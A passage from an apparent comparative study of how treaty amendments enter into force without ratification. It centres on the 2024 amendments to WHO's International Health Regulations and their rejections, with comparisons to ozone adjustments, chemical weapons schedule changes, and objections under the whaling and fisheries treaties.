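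No reservation in the published record of the 2005 Regulations has come close to the threshold number of objections. The United States accepted the Regulations on condition that it could leave some duties to its fifty states, in line with its federal constitution. Iran was the only government to object formally, saying that this let parts of the country exempt themselves, and the reservation stood. EU governments instead declared their understanding that the United States still accepted its obligations in full.

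Under Article 59, which also sets the deadlines, a state that cannot change its laws before an amendment takes effect may declare what remains to be done and take up to twelve more months to do it. Like the one-year exemption in SOLAS, this extension is for governments that accept the rule but need longer to carry it out.

### Two years to shorten a deadline

WHO's members amended the 2005 text only once before the COVID-19 pandemic, to count yellow fever vaccination as giving lifelong protection. In response to the pandemic, the United States proposed a broad set of amendments in January 2022. At the Assembly that May, governments could agree only on the part about deadlines.

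| For an amendment to the Regulations | Before | After the 2022 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reject it or make a reservation | 18 months | 10 months |
| Time until it enters into force | 24 months | 12 months |
| Time for others to object to a reservation | 6 months | 3 months |

All these periods start when the Director-General sends a notice. The amendment that shortened them was still subject to the old deadlines, so WHO gave governments until 1 December 2023 to refuse it. The new periods took effect on 31 May 2024, two years after the notice.

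Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected them. Iran gave no reason. The Dutch government said it could not complete its constitutional procedures in time and promised to withdraw the rejection once it had. New Zealand rejected the amendments because it wanted more time to consider the change and had no other way to get it. Slovakia's new government was worried that other proposals then under negotiation could conflict with the country's constitution, and it did not want less time to examine them.

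### What the 2024 amendments added

The Assembly adopted the 2024 amendments on 1 June 2024, one day after the shorter deadlines took effect. Governments had submitted more than 300 proposals, from small corrections to demands for guaranteed access to vaccines, but agreed on a much smaller set.

The best-known change is a new, highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". WHO could already declare a public health emergency of international concern, as it did for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. To count as a pandemic emergency, such an emergency must be caused by a communicable disease. It must be spreading widely or at high risk of doing so, overwhelming health systems or threatening to, and causing or threatening serious social and economic disruption. It must also require rapid and closely coordinated international action. The Director-General decides whether an emergency qualifies, after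 hearing from a committee of experts.

Each state must also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The core capacities now include access to health services and products, and dealing with misinformation. WHO gained a mandate to help countries obtain vaccines, tests and treatments in an emergency. A new financial mechanism is meant to steer existing money towards poorer countries but has no fund of its own. A committee of all the parties will discuss how well the Regulations are working.

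Much of this is cautious. The text often qualifies a state's duties with phrases such as "subject to applicable law and available resources". The new committee may only advise and assist, in a "non-punitive" manner, although the United States and the EU had wanted a stronger body to check compliance. Munoz Tellez of the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argues that WHO gained no enforcement power and that its recommendations remain non-binding.

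WHO sent its notice only on 19 September 2024, after matching the six official language versions. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to refuse, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, 475 days after adoption. That is about as long as the sixteen months the IMO usually allows for a MARPOL amendment. Without the 2022 change, the process would have taken another year.

The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus, although some governments had not decided to accept them. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows WHO's negotiations, reported that Slovakia dissociated itself from the amendments immediately after their adoption. Iran, Switzerland, Argentina and the Holy See said they would have to examine the text at home, while Britain and the Netherlands left the decision to incoming governments. The right to refuse later probably made consensus easier to reach,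 because a doubtful government did not need to fight the text in the Assembly. At the IMO, opponents of the shipping framework felt they had to fight it before adoption.

### Eleven rejections

Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments. Ten of the letters reached WHO in the last sixteen days before the deadline.

| State | Received in 2025 | Reason given to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February | Parliament had yet to approve |
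| Israel | 4 July | "The continuation of the current circumstances" |
| Canada | 8 July | Needed time to finish its treaty procedure |
| Czech Republic | 14 July | Constitutional requirements not yet met |
| Germany | 14 July | Legislation still under way |
| Philippines | 15 July | Domestic legal requirements not yet met |
| Austria | 17 July | Preliminary, until parliament approved |
| United States | 17 July | None in the letter |
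| Argentina | 18 July | A review of legal, institutional and budgetary implications |
| Italy | 18 July | None |
| Brazil | 19 July | Congress had to approve |

Seven of the eleven did not object to the content. Canada, Brazil and the Philippines praised the amendments in the same letters that rejected them, and Germany said it greatly regretted having to send its own. All seven needed approval at home before taking on new obligations, under their constitutions or treaty procedures, and could not get it within ten months. The extra year under Article 59 did not help, because it applies only once a state has accepted the amendment. MARPOL provides for this situation by letting a party declare that an amendment will bind it only with its express approval. The health regulations have no such provision, so these governments rejected the amendments and planned to withdraw the rejection after a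 vote in parliament, which made the opt-out procedure work like ratification for them.

The shorter deadline made this more likely. The European Commission proposed in late 2024 that EU members accept the amendments in the Union's interest, but their governments did not adopt the decision until 26 May 2025, when eight of the ten months had passed. Five EU members rejected the amendments, and Hungary, which accepted them, told WHO that the time left was too short for its legislative procedure. Some of these countries might not have rejected the amendments under the old eighteen-month deadline, but the Netherlands did not expect to be ready even by March 2026, when that deadline would have fallen.

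Germany and Canada have since withdrawn their rejections. Germany's constitution required an act of parliament, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*, and the act needed the consent of the upper house, which represents the states.

The other four rejections look more durable. Argentina's government had announced in February 2025 that it would leave WHO. Israel did not say which circumstances it meant, though it left open the possibility of accepting the amendments later. Italy's letter gave no grounds, but the news agency report *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*, from 9colonne, says that Italy and the United States both had strong reservations about the amendments' content. In October 2026 the United States, Israel and Argentina also opposed a UN declaration on pandemics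 that 153 countries supported, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

### Two reservations

Switzerland and the Holy See accepted the amendments with reservations. Switzerland's reservation concerned the new duty to deal with misinformation and disinformation when communicating about health risks. It said it would keep giving the public objective information under its own epidemics law, with strict regard for freedom of expression.

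The Holy See's reservations came from its unusual status as a party to the Regulations that is not a member of WHO. It reserved the right to decide case by case whether to follow the new financial mechanism, and it refused to let the Assembly, where it has no vote, settle any dispute between it and WHO. It also attached declarations of how it interprets the text, for example that "health services" could not be read to include abortion. These declarations did not go through the procedure for reservations.

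WHO circulated the reservations on 8 August 2025. Most parties had three months to object, until 8 November. The four that had rejected the 2022 amendments still had six months, so neither reservation could become final before 8 February 2026.

### The American rejection

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments after doing more than any other country to start the process that led to them. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits it with setting the amendments in motion, and the Biden administration endorsed the result in 2024. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO and stated in the same order that the revised Regulations would not bind the United States.

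Such an order has no effect under the Regulations, because a government that does not notify WHO of its rejection is taken to have accepted the amendments. The administration therefore had to send a letter, which WHO received on 17 July 2025, two days before the deadline. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio said in a joint statement, published the next day by the US health department (HHS), that the amendments would otherwise have bound the country "regardless of our withdrawal from the WHO".

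Their main objection was to a loss of sovereignty. They said the amendments greatly expanded WHO's authority, gave its directives undue influence over American health policy, and used terms so vague that a response to an outbreak might focus on solidarity instead of speed. They also complained that the public had too little input and that WHO was open to political influence, above all from China. Finally, they said the text could stifle scientific debate by encouraging governments to manage public information, and that it compelled countries to adopt digital health documents.

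The text gives the sovereignty objection little support. A British health minister told parliament in the same week that WHO's recommendations in an emergency are non-binding and that each state decides on its own response (UK Parliament's *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025)). The minister added that no proposal in the talks would have let WHO impose lockdowns or vaccination on Britain. The claim about digital documents is wrong, because the amended Article 35 lets states issue health documents on paper or digitally.

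The worry about speech has more basis. The amendments require every state to build a capacity for "addressing misinformation and disinformation", but define neither term. Switzerland had the same concern and dealt with it by entering a reservation to two short passages. The United States could have done the same but instead rejected the amendments, which suggests that it objected to WHO's role as a whole.

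The US withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice, provided it had paid its dues for the current year. *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that WHO has questioned whether the withdrawal can be complete while contributions remain unpaid. In January 2026, WHO referred the issues to its Executive Board (WHO, 2026).

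The United States' rejection in July 2025 covered only the 2024 amendments and left the older text of the Regulations in place. However, KFF reports that the administration no longer considers itself bound by the Regulations at all. *Update from the World Health Organization*, written by WHO staff members Shideed and Barragán Montes after the country left WHO, still lists it as a party.

WHO seems to have the better case. A state can be a party to the Regulations without being a WHO member, as the Holy See is, and Article 64 lets a non-member party withdraw on six months' notice. Leaving WHO would therefore not by itself end the obligation to report outbreaks. The argument is not conclusive, because Article 64 was probably written for states that joined as non-members, and nothing in the Regulations deals directly with a member that leaves WHO. The dispute matters little in practice, since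 nobody can make the United States report.

### Three versions at once

Shideed and Barragán Montes, who work on the Regulations at WHO, counted three versions in force after Germany withdrew its rejection. The newest text bound 184 of the 197 parties, a total that includes Palestine, which joined in December 2025. Nine parties were bound by the text as amended in 2014 and 2022, and Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia only by the 2014 version. Canada has since withdrawn its rejection and moved from the second group to the first. Before it did, the newest text did not apply in about 13 percent of pairs of states, the measure Bélanger and Morin use for the split.

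States not bound by the 2022 amendments kept the older, longer deadlines for rejecting later changes. The Netherlands had already rejected the 2024 amendments, but Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had until 19 March 2026 to do so, eight months longer than everyone else. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2026 for any of the three that did not reject them. Such a state is now bound by the 2024 amendments but not those of 2022, so it will again have eighteen months to reject the next amendments, which will again enter into force on two different dates.

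Some of the states that accepted the amendments did not have to apply them in practice until later. Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa asked for extra time, which ran out for all eight on the same day in September 2026.

WHO has dealt with the overlap mostly by asking governments to be flexible. In November 2025, WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), a letter to all parties, invited them to accept vaccination certificates in either the old or the new format, so that travellers would not be stopped at a border because two countries used different versions. It asked ports to accept ships' health declarations under either of two names, since the amendments had changed "Maritime" to "Ship" in the title. WHO also kept the old self-assessment form for the reports that states submitted in 2026.

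These problems are small and easy to solve. A state that rejected the amendments would also still receive WHO's warnings and recommendations during a pandemic emergency, the new alert level. The level's absence from the law that applies to that state looks more serious, but every pandemic emergency is also a public health emergency of international concern, which the older text already covers.

It is less clear how the new committee should treat states that rejected the amendments. The amendments open the committee to "all States Parties", but the article that creates it does not apply to those states. The committee first met from 31 August to 2 September 2026 to settle by consensus its own working rules and those of the financial mechanism. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, criticised the draft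 rules for weakening governments' control over WHO's staff.

### Did being bound change what governments did?

In aviation and shipping, a state or shipowner that ignores a rule may lose access to foreign airports or ports. The health regulations carry no equivalent penalty, so they are a better test of whether a binding rule changes conduct by itself. Compliance has been poor, particularly with duties that cost money or carry political risk.

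States had five years from 2007 to build their core capacities, and could get two extensions of two years each. By November 2014, a few months after the first extension expired, only 64 parties had told WHO that they met the requirements, while 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not replied. Almost all had been legally bound since 2007. Many were poor countries that had become bound by not objecting in 2005 and could not afford the laboratories and trained staff they needed to comply.

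WHO's review committee on the pandemic concluded in 2021 that failures to comply with the Regulations, especially on preparedness, helped make COVID-19 a protracted emergency. Rich countries also did badly, although many had scored highly in earlier assessments of their capacities. This suggests that the assessments measured laboratories and plans more than a government's readiness to act.

On reporting, the comparison with SARS is somewhat encouraging. The first known SARS patient fell ill in southern China in November 2002, and China's health ministry reported the outbreak to WHO about three months later, in February, though the Regulations did not then require it to. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019, and WHO learned of the cluster on 31 December. According to WHO (2026), it immediately asked China for more information. By WHO's chronology, Chinese officials supplied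 it on 3 January, although the Regulations call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

The new duty may have contributed to the faster report, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. China had built a national reporting system after the embarrassment of SARS, and news travelled much faster online. WHO first learned of the outbreak from a notice published by the Wuhan health authorities and from an internet-based disease alert service, before China had notified it of anything. An independent panel led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf thought that WHO could have declared an emergency about a week earlier. The panel blamed both the alert system's slow procedures and the conduct of individual governments. Neither review ruled on whether China had broken the Regulations.

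The evidence on travel restrictions is clearer. When WHO declared the emergency in January 2020, it advised against them. Dozens of countries restricted travellers from China anyway, and by late April every destination in the world had some restriction, according to the UN's tourism agency. These restrictions could be lawful, because Article 43 lets a state go further than WHO advises if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would work. WHO's advice may also have been wrong for some countries, since islands such as New Zealand kept the virus out for long periods by closing their borders.

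But Article 43 also requires a government that seriously disrupts international traffic to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, which takes little more than a letter. A group of international lawyers wrote in *The Lancet* in February 2020 that at least two-thirds of the countries with restrictions had not met this requirement. Earlier, during the West African Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended.

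These restrictions also discourage the reporting on which the system depends. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. A government that reports an outbreak may therefore lose tourists and trade, whereas shipowners get into port more easily if they comply with safety rules. The 2024 amendments do little to fix this problem. Governments discussed tightening Article 43 but agreed only that the Director-General could help the states concerned to talk to each other.

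The Regulations may still have an effect. They gave every country an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and officials who want to report an outbreak can point to a legal duty when their superiors hesitate. Nobody can test the effect by comparing how bound and unbound countries behaved in 2020, because practically every state was a party.

The rejections of 2025 allow such a comparison for the first time, though a limited one. Brazil told WHO in its rejection letter that it had already begun discussing internally how to adjust its institutions to the amendments, and the Philippines said it was taking steps to carry them out. France accepted the amendments and then took another year to apply them. So in the first year, two countries that rejected the amendments may have done as much to follow them as one that accepted them. All three governments supported the amendments, and that support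 probably mattered more than whether they were legally bound. A broader comparison will not be possible until at least 2027, when states first report to the Assembly using a form revised for the new text.

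## Ozone, chemical weapons and whaling: stricter and looser versions of the procedure

A government can reject an amendment to the health regulations and not be bound by it. The ozone treaty does not allow this when its parties tighten existing limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection suspends a change to the technical annexes until all the parties meet and decide. The whaling convention is much looser, because a government that objects to a catch limit can continue hunting.

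### Ozone: no right to refuse

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country has joined it. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical already listed in the protocol by an "adjustment", which needs no ratification. To add a new chemical they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Paragraph 9 of *Article 2*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out how an adjustment works. The parties receive the proposal at least six months before they meet, and must make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt it by two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all parties six months after the UN formally notifies them, unless their decision sets another date. A party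 may set stricter limits for itself, but not looser ones.

If all 198 parties voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes. Developing countries could supply all of them, but the adjustment would also need a majority of the fifty or so industrialised countries, so either group can block it. Under the original protocol, the two-thirds majority instead had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the biggest users a veto, much as the IMO's tonnage threshold does for the biggest ship registers. The 1990 London amendment replaced this requirement with the two group majorities, as UNEP's text of the changes shows.

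Governments had recently rejected a milder procedure, under which some treaties would enter into force automatically for every state that did not vote against them or opt out. Helfer, in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, cites a 1985 UN review that recorded "vociferous objections" when UN staff suggested it. Two years later, governments accepted a procedure with no opt-out, probably because it was narrow. An adjustment can change how much of a chemical a state may produce or use, and how fast it must cut, but only for chemicals the state has already agreed to control.

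The procedure is also quick. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect for every party eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

### Bringing a phase-out forward by ten years

In September 2007 the parties used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). Industry had adopted these refrigerants and foam-making chemicals as less harmful substitutes for the original ozone-destroying substances. The new limits come from UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, and the old phase-out dates come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the talks, *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007*.

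| | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Old end date | 2030 | 2040 |
| New end date | 2020 | 2030 |
| Steps on the way | Cuts of 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015 | Freeze in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010, then cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025 |
| Allowance for servicing | 0.5% until 2030 | 2.5% a year on average until 2040 |

Kuwait thought a faster phase-out unrealistic given rising demand in Asia, and China pointed to the lack of alternative technologies. Brazil and Argentina had proposed a faster phase-out but wanted a legal link between the new limits and money to pay for them. Under the compromise, developing countries accepted larger cuts in return for a later baseline, which helped those whose use was still growing. The parties also agreed that the protocol's Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for the phase-out in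 poorer ones, would have "stable and sufficient" funding to cover all the agreed extra costs.

They did all this by consensus. Grist, an environmental news outlet, reports that the protocol's parties did not vote on anything until 2016, and there is no known case of a vote on an adjustment since. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered in 2007, because a government that held out for too much could have been outvoted and bound anyway. But the money would have been a good reason to agree even without that risk, and the two effects are hard to separate. According to InforMEA, a UN treaty portal, the parties adjusted the HCFC limits again in 2018, mainly to let industrialised countries use their small servicing allowance for a few more purposes, such as fire protection equipment.

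Amendments had spread much more slowly. When the parties met in 2007, 186 of the 191 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990, but only 132 had ratified the Beijing Amendment of 1999, which added controls on HCFC production. Thirteen parties had not ratified the 1992 amendment that first brought HCFCs under the protocol, so they had no HCFC limit for the adjustment to tighten. An adjustment binds every party only once all of them have ratified the underlying amendment. All eventually did, helped by the fund and by restrictions on trade with countries that had not ratified.

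### Chemical weapons: an objection that buys time

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and is very hard to amend in the ordinary way. Under *Article XV*, a majority of all parties must vote for an amendment with nobody voting against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Technical and administrative changes to most parts of the annexes follow an easier route:

1. Any party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it.
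2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, recommends adopting or rejecting the proposal within 90 days of receiving it.
3. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
4. If even one party objects, the Conference, where all parties sit, decides at its next session. It looks for consensus first but can decide by a two-thirds vote.
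5. A change that passes takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or Conference sets another period.

Some draft AI agreements borrow the 90-day rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that rule, the other parties can overrule an objector, whereas a single objection blocks a change under the Council of Europe's veto procedures. The overruled party must then comply, because the convention doesn't let individual parties opt out of a change.

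Governments first used this procedure to expand Schedule 1, the list of chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. States must declare the facilities that handle more than small amounts of these chemicals and open them to inspection. The list had not changed since the convention took effect in 1997, and it left out the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. A woman in nearby Amesbury later died after spraying herself with the poison from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

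Two rival proposals followed. Most of the dates below come from the Conference's decisions, which appear in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

| Stage | Proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 16 October 2018: two families of Novichoks | 29 November 2018: five groups of chemicals |
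| Executive Council | 14 January 2019: recommends adoption | 25 February 2019: does not recommend adoption |
| Objection | April 2019, by Russia | Within 90 days, by a party the decision does not name |
| Revision | None | 24 September 2019: Russia drops the fifth group |
| Conference adopts | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| In force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

According to Sanders-Zakre (2019), in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, the Council approved the joint proposal by consensus, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision. The Council rejected Russia's proposal because of its fifth group, which the OPCW's staff thought might not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, Russia then proposed merging the two texts, but the three Western governments refused. Russia withdrew the fifth group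 once it was clear that it had too little support, leaving four groups that the others could accept.

At the Conference, the chair brought down the gavel once for both proposals. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), an eyewitness report, says that this took a few seconds and that delegates applauded.

Russia's objection delayed the Novichok listing by about eight months. Without the objection, the 90 days would have run out in mid-April 2019, and the change could have taken effect that October. In return, Russia got most of its own list adopted, but it probably could not have blocked the joint proposal for good. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* records that two days after the applause, the same Conference passed the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, over Russian and Chinese opposition. A vote on Novichoks might have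 gone similarly.

The changes took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The Canadian government's treaty series gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada, which had co-sponsored one of the proposals. The series does not explain the later date, which may reflect changes to domestic law.

### Why the list lagged for two decades

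Procedure accounts for very little of the delay in listing Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations to avoid exposing intelligence sources or drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. People can also learn what to look for from a public list of dangerous things. The three governments came forward only after the attack, by which time a former Soviet chemist had already published the structures.

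The gap did less harm than it might have because the convention's basic ban doesn't depend on the list. Article II treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its purpose is one the convention permits, so using a Novichok was already illegal in 2018. Listing it only added declarations and inspections. The broad ban was useful again in August 2020, when someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was not on the list but was similar to the ones added less than three months earlier. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that April that one of the new entries covered a single chemical and left out its close relatives.

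### Whaling: object and carry on

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, sets catch limits and hunting seasons in a schedule. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) can amend the schedule with three-quarters of the votes cast. Under Article V, an amendment takes effect 90 days after the IWC notifies governments of it. If any government objects in that time, the amendment waits another 90 days for everyone, so that others can decide whether they still want to be bound when a competitor is not. It then binds all governments except the objectors, however many object. Objectors need not give a reason or accept an alternative limit, and an objection lasts until the government withdraws it.

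In July 1982 the IWC voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The measure needed 24 of the 32 votes cast for or against. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection.

The others kept hunting. WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations Since the IWC Whaling Moratorium* (2007) lists 4,969 whales killed under objection in the 1985/86 season, all of them minke whales caught by Japan and the Soviet Union in the Southern Hemisphere. It lists 6,176 for the next season, including 379 caught by Norway. These countries hunted openly, and the IWC's *Total catches since 1986* has a separate category for whaling under objection.

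Japan killed 5,519 whales under its objection over three seasons. It then withdrew the objection after the United States threatened to shut its boats out of American fishing grounds, according to Statista, a data company. As in shipping, the legal right to refuse was much less useful once another country controlled access to something the objector needed. A second gap in the convention lets governments license whaling for scientific research. Japan killed 17,637 whales under such permits between 1987 and 2019, more than three times as many as under its objection. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research.

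Japan could not reinstate its objection, because the deadline for objecting had passed in the early 1980s. In September 2018 it asked the IWC to allow some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It announced in December that it would leave, and did so on 30 June 2019. The next day it began commercial whaling, but only in its own waters. The IWC's rules no longer bind Japan, but Japan also gave up whaling in the Antarctic, which left the whales of the Southern Ocean better off.

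Norway never withdrew its objection. It paused its commercial hunt for several years, resumed it in 1993 under quotas it sets itself, and had killed more than 11,800 minke whales by the mid-2010s, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. Iceland had not objected in 1982, but it left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, which several members refused to recognise. Norway, Iceland and Japan have also entered reservations to parts of the treaty that bans international trade in whale products, and Norway exports whale meat to Japan.

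EIA (2024), an environmental campaign group, puts the three countries' catch since 1986 at more than 44,000 whales, counting objections, reservations, research permits and Japan's hunting as a non-member. That is a large catch under a moratorium, but small compared with the about 2.9 million whales killed by whalers in the twentieth century, and several species have begun to recover. The moratorium has lasted despite its exemptions because few countries still wanted to hunt. It is also hard to lift, since that would take the same three-quarters majority. The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* reports that a recent attempt, led by countries in West and Central Africa with Antigua and Barbuda, failed.

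### Turbot, and a duty to give reasons

The same kind of objection does more damage when many fleets want the same fish. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing in international waters off eastern Canada. For 1995 it limited the catch of Greenland halibut, also called turbot, to 27,000 tonnes. In a close vote, its members gave Canada 16,300 tonnes and the EU only 3,400, although the EU's Spanish boats had been catching most of the fish. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If the EU had caught that much and everyone else had caught their full share, the total would have been about 42,000 tonnes, 56 percent over the limit.

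Canada responded with force in March 1995, when its patrol vessels chased the Spanish trawler *Estai* in international waters, fired across its bow and seized it. The two sides settled in April with a new division of the catch and stricter inspections.

In 2007 NAFO's members agreed to keep the right to object but attach conditions to it. An objecting government must now explain its reasons and say what it will do instead to conserve the stock. A panel of experts can review the objection and make recommendations. This change amended the convention, so it needed approval from three-quarters of the members and took effect only in May 2017.

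The South Pacific's fisheries treaty, adopted in 2009, is stricter. Members can object to a rule only on the grounds that it discriminates unjustifiably against them or conflicts with the treaty or the law of the sea, and a panel reviews every objection. In 2013 Russia objected because it had received no share of the jack mackerel catch. Within about three months the panel found that the rule discriminated against Russia, but it rejected the quota Russia had set for itself. It recommended instead that Russia fish only what the other members left uncaught, which would not raise the total catch.

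### Speed, coverage and the risk of departure

The whaling convention can put a rule into force the fastest, in 90 days or roughly twice that if someone objects, because dissenters can stay out and nobody has to persuade or pay them. An ozone adjustment takes about eight months from adoption and covers every party to the underlying controls, but in 2007 the parties had to agree on funding first. A technical change to the chemical weapons annexes takes about nine months from an unopposed recommendation. The Novichok listing took almost seventeen months, but it bound every party, including Russia.

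A state that cannot refuse a rule can still leave the treaty. The ozone and chemical weapons agreements both permit withdrawal, but no state has left either. Canada, Iceland and Japan all left the whaling convention, even though it gives members a broad right to object. Whether a state leaves probably depends more on what it would lose than on how freely it can object. A country that left the ozone protocol would face trade restrictions, and a developing country would also lose its funding, whereas a country that leaves the whaling convention loses little beyond its vote.

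The right to object may still keep some dissenting countries in an organisation. Norway and Japan both wanted to hunt whales commercially. Norway kept its objection and remains a member of the International Whaling Commission, bound by its other rules. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and eventually left.

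## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each procedure in the table puts a changed rule into force without waiting for governments to ratify it. The procedures differ most in what a government can do about a change it dislikes.

| Procedure | Who votes | Majority | Time to refuse | Collective block | Individual exit | Shortest time from adoption to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
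| ICAO standards | Council (40 of 193 members since November 2026) | Two-thirds | About 3 months | Majority of all members (97) | Yes, at any time, except from the rules of the air over the high seas | About 3 months, usually 4 |
| SOLAS, technical chapters | Parties present | Two-thirds | At least 1 year, 2 by default | More than a third of the parties, or half the world's tonnage | Yes, by objection | 18 months |
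| MARPOL annexes | Parties present | Two-thirds | At least 10 months | A third of the parties, or half the world's tonnage | Yes, by objecting or by insisting on express approval | 16 months |
| Health regulations | WHO members | Simple majority, in practice consensus | 10 months | None | Yes, by rejection or reservation | 12 months from WHO's notice |
| Ozone adjustments | Parties present | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both developing and industrialised countries | None | None | None | 6 months from the UN's notice, unless the parties choose another date |
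| Chemical weapons annexes | Executive Council (41 members), then all parties if anyone objects | Two-thirds of the parties voting, if consensus fails | 90 days | None, but one objection sends the change to all the parties | None | About 9 months from the Council's recommendation |

Changes that dissenting states cannot opt out of tend to be harder to adopt or easier to block. An ozone adjustment needs majorities in two groups of countries, while the health regulations, which any state can refuse for itself, need only a simple majority. A 1992 IMO protocol on liability for oil spills follows a similar pattern, according to Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance) w umowach zawieranych pod auspicjami Międzynarodowej Organizacji*. Governments can change the limits on what a shipowner owes after a spill by tacit acceptance, and the new limits bind every party that does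 not leave the protocol. But a quarter of the parties can block a change, and the process takes about three years. By 2022 governments had used it once, in 2000. The whaling convention is an exception, because it requires a three-quarters majority even though states can opt out freely.

### The pull of the default

Governments seldom refuse an aviation or shipping amendment, but several refused the whaling moratorium and eleven refused the health amendments of 2024. One possible reason refusals are rare is that governments, like people, tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing.

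Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, found support for this in how treaties let states vary their commitments. Some treaties send disputes to the International Court of Justice unless a party opts out, while others do so only for parties that opt in. The choice is legally much the same, but 80 percent of states kept the court's jurisdiction under the opt-out clauses and only a small percentage chose it under the opt-in clauses, according to Hyvarinen's summary in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*. Under the UN climate convention, which has an opt-in clause, only the Netherlands had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Galbraith argues that behavioural economics explains this better than the usual assumption that states weigh costs and benefits rationally. Broude (2015), in *International Law as Behavior Symposium*, accepts the finding and asks whether negotiators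 are aware of such biases in themselves and in the governments they negotiate with.

The comparison covers different treaties, so some of the gap may have other causes. Governments that distrusted the court may have insisted on opt-in clauses in the treaties they cared about most. Accepting a court also costs nothing until somebody sues, whereas a new fire rule costs money from the start. Another of Galbraith's findings suggests that the default doesn't explain the whole gap. States join optional protocols (separate agreements attached to a treaty) much more often than they use opt-in clauses inside the treaty itself, although both require a deliberate act, probably because a separate document gets more attention.

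The IMO offers a closer comparison because it used both defaults for the same kind of rule. Between 1962 and 1973 it adopted seven groups of technical amendments under explicit acceptance, and only one entered into force. Under tacit acceptance, Marciniak counts 181 amendments to SOLAS and 85 to MARPOL by 2022, and knows of no case of states collectively blocking one. The difference need not come from any bias in how officials think, since a ministry with too much work would produce the same result.

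The default rule does not explain the health rejections well, because silence counted as consent there too. Germany, Canada and others sent rejections because their own law did not let them stay silent. Similarly, Finland regularly objects to IMO shipping amendments while it completes its domestic procedures, then withdraws the objection. Costa Rica has gone further, declaring when it joined several conventions that any later amendment will need its express consent. If many governments did this, tacit acceptance would become explicit acceptance again.

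### What it costs to stay out

Shipping fits the second explanation best. Inspectors may still enforce a rule against a shipowner whose flag state has objected to it, so objecting achieves little. Whaling also fits, because Norway could keep hunting in its own waters with little penalty and has kept its objection for over forty years, while Japan gave up its objection when it stood to lose access to American fishing grounds. The health regulations impose no comparable penalty, and more governments refused.

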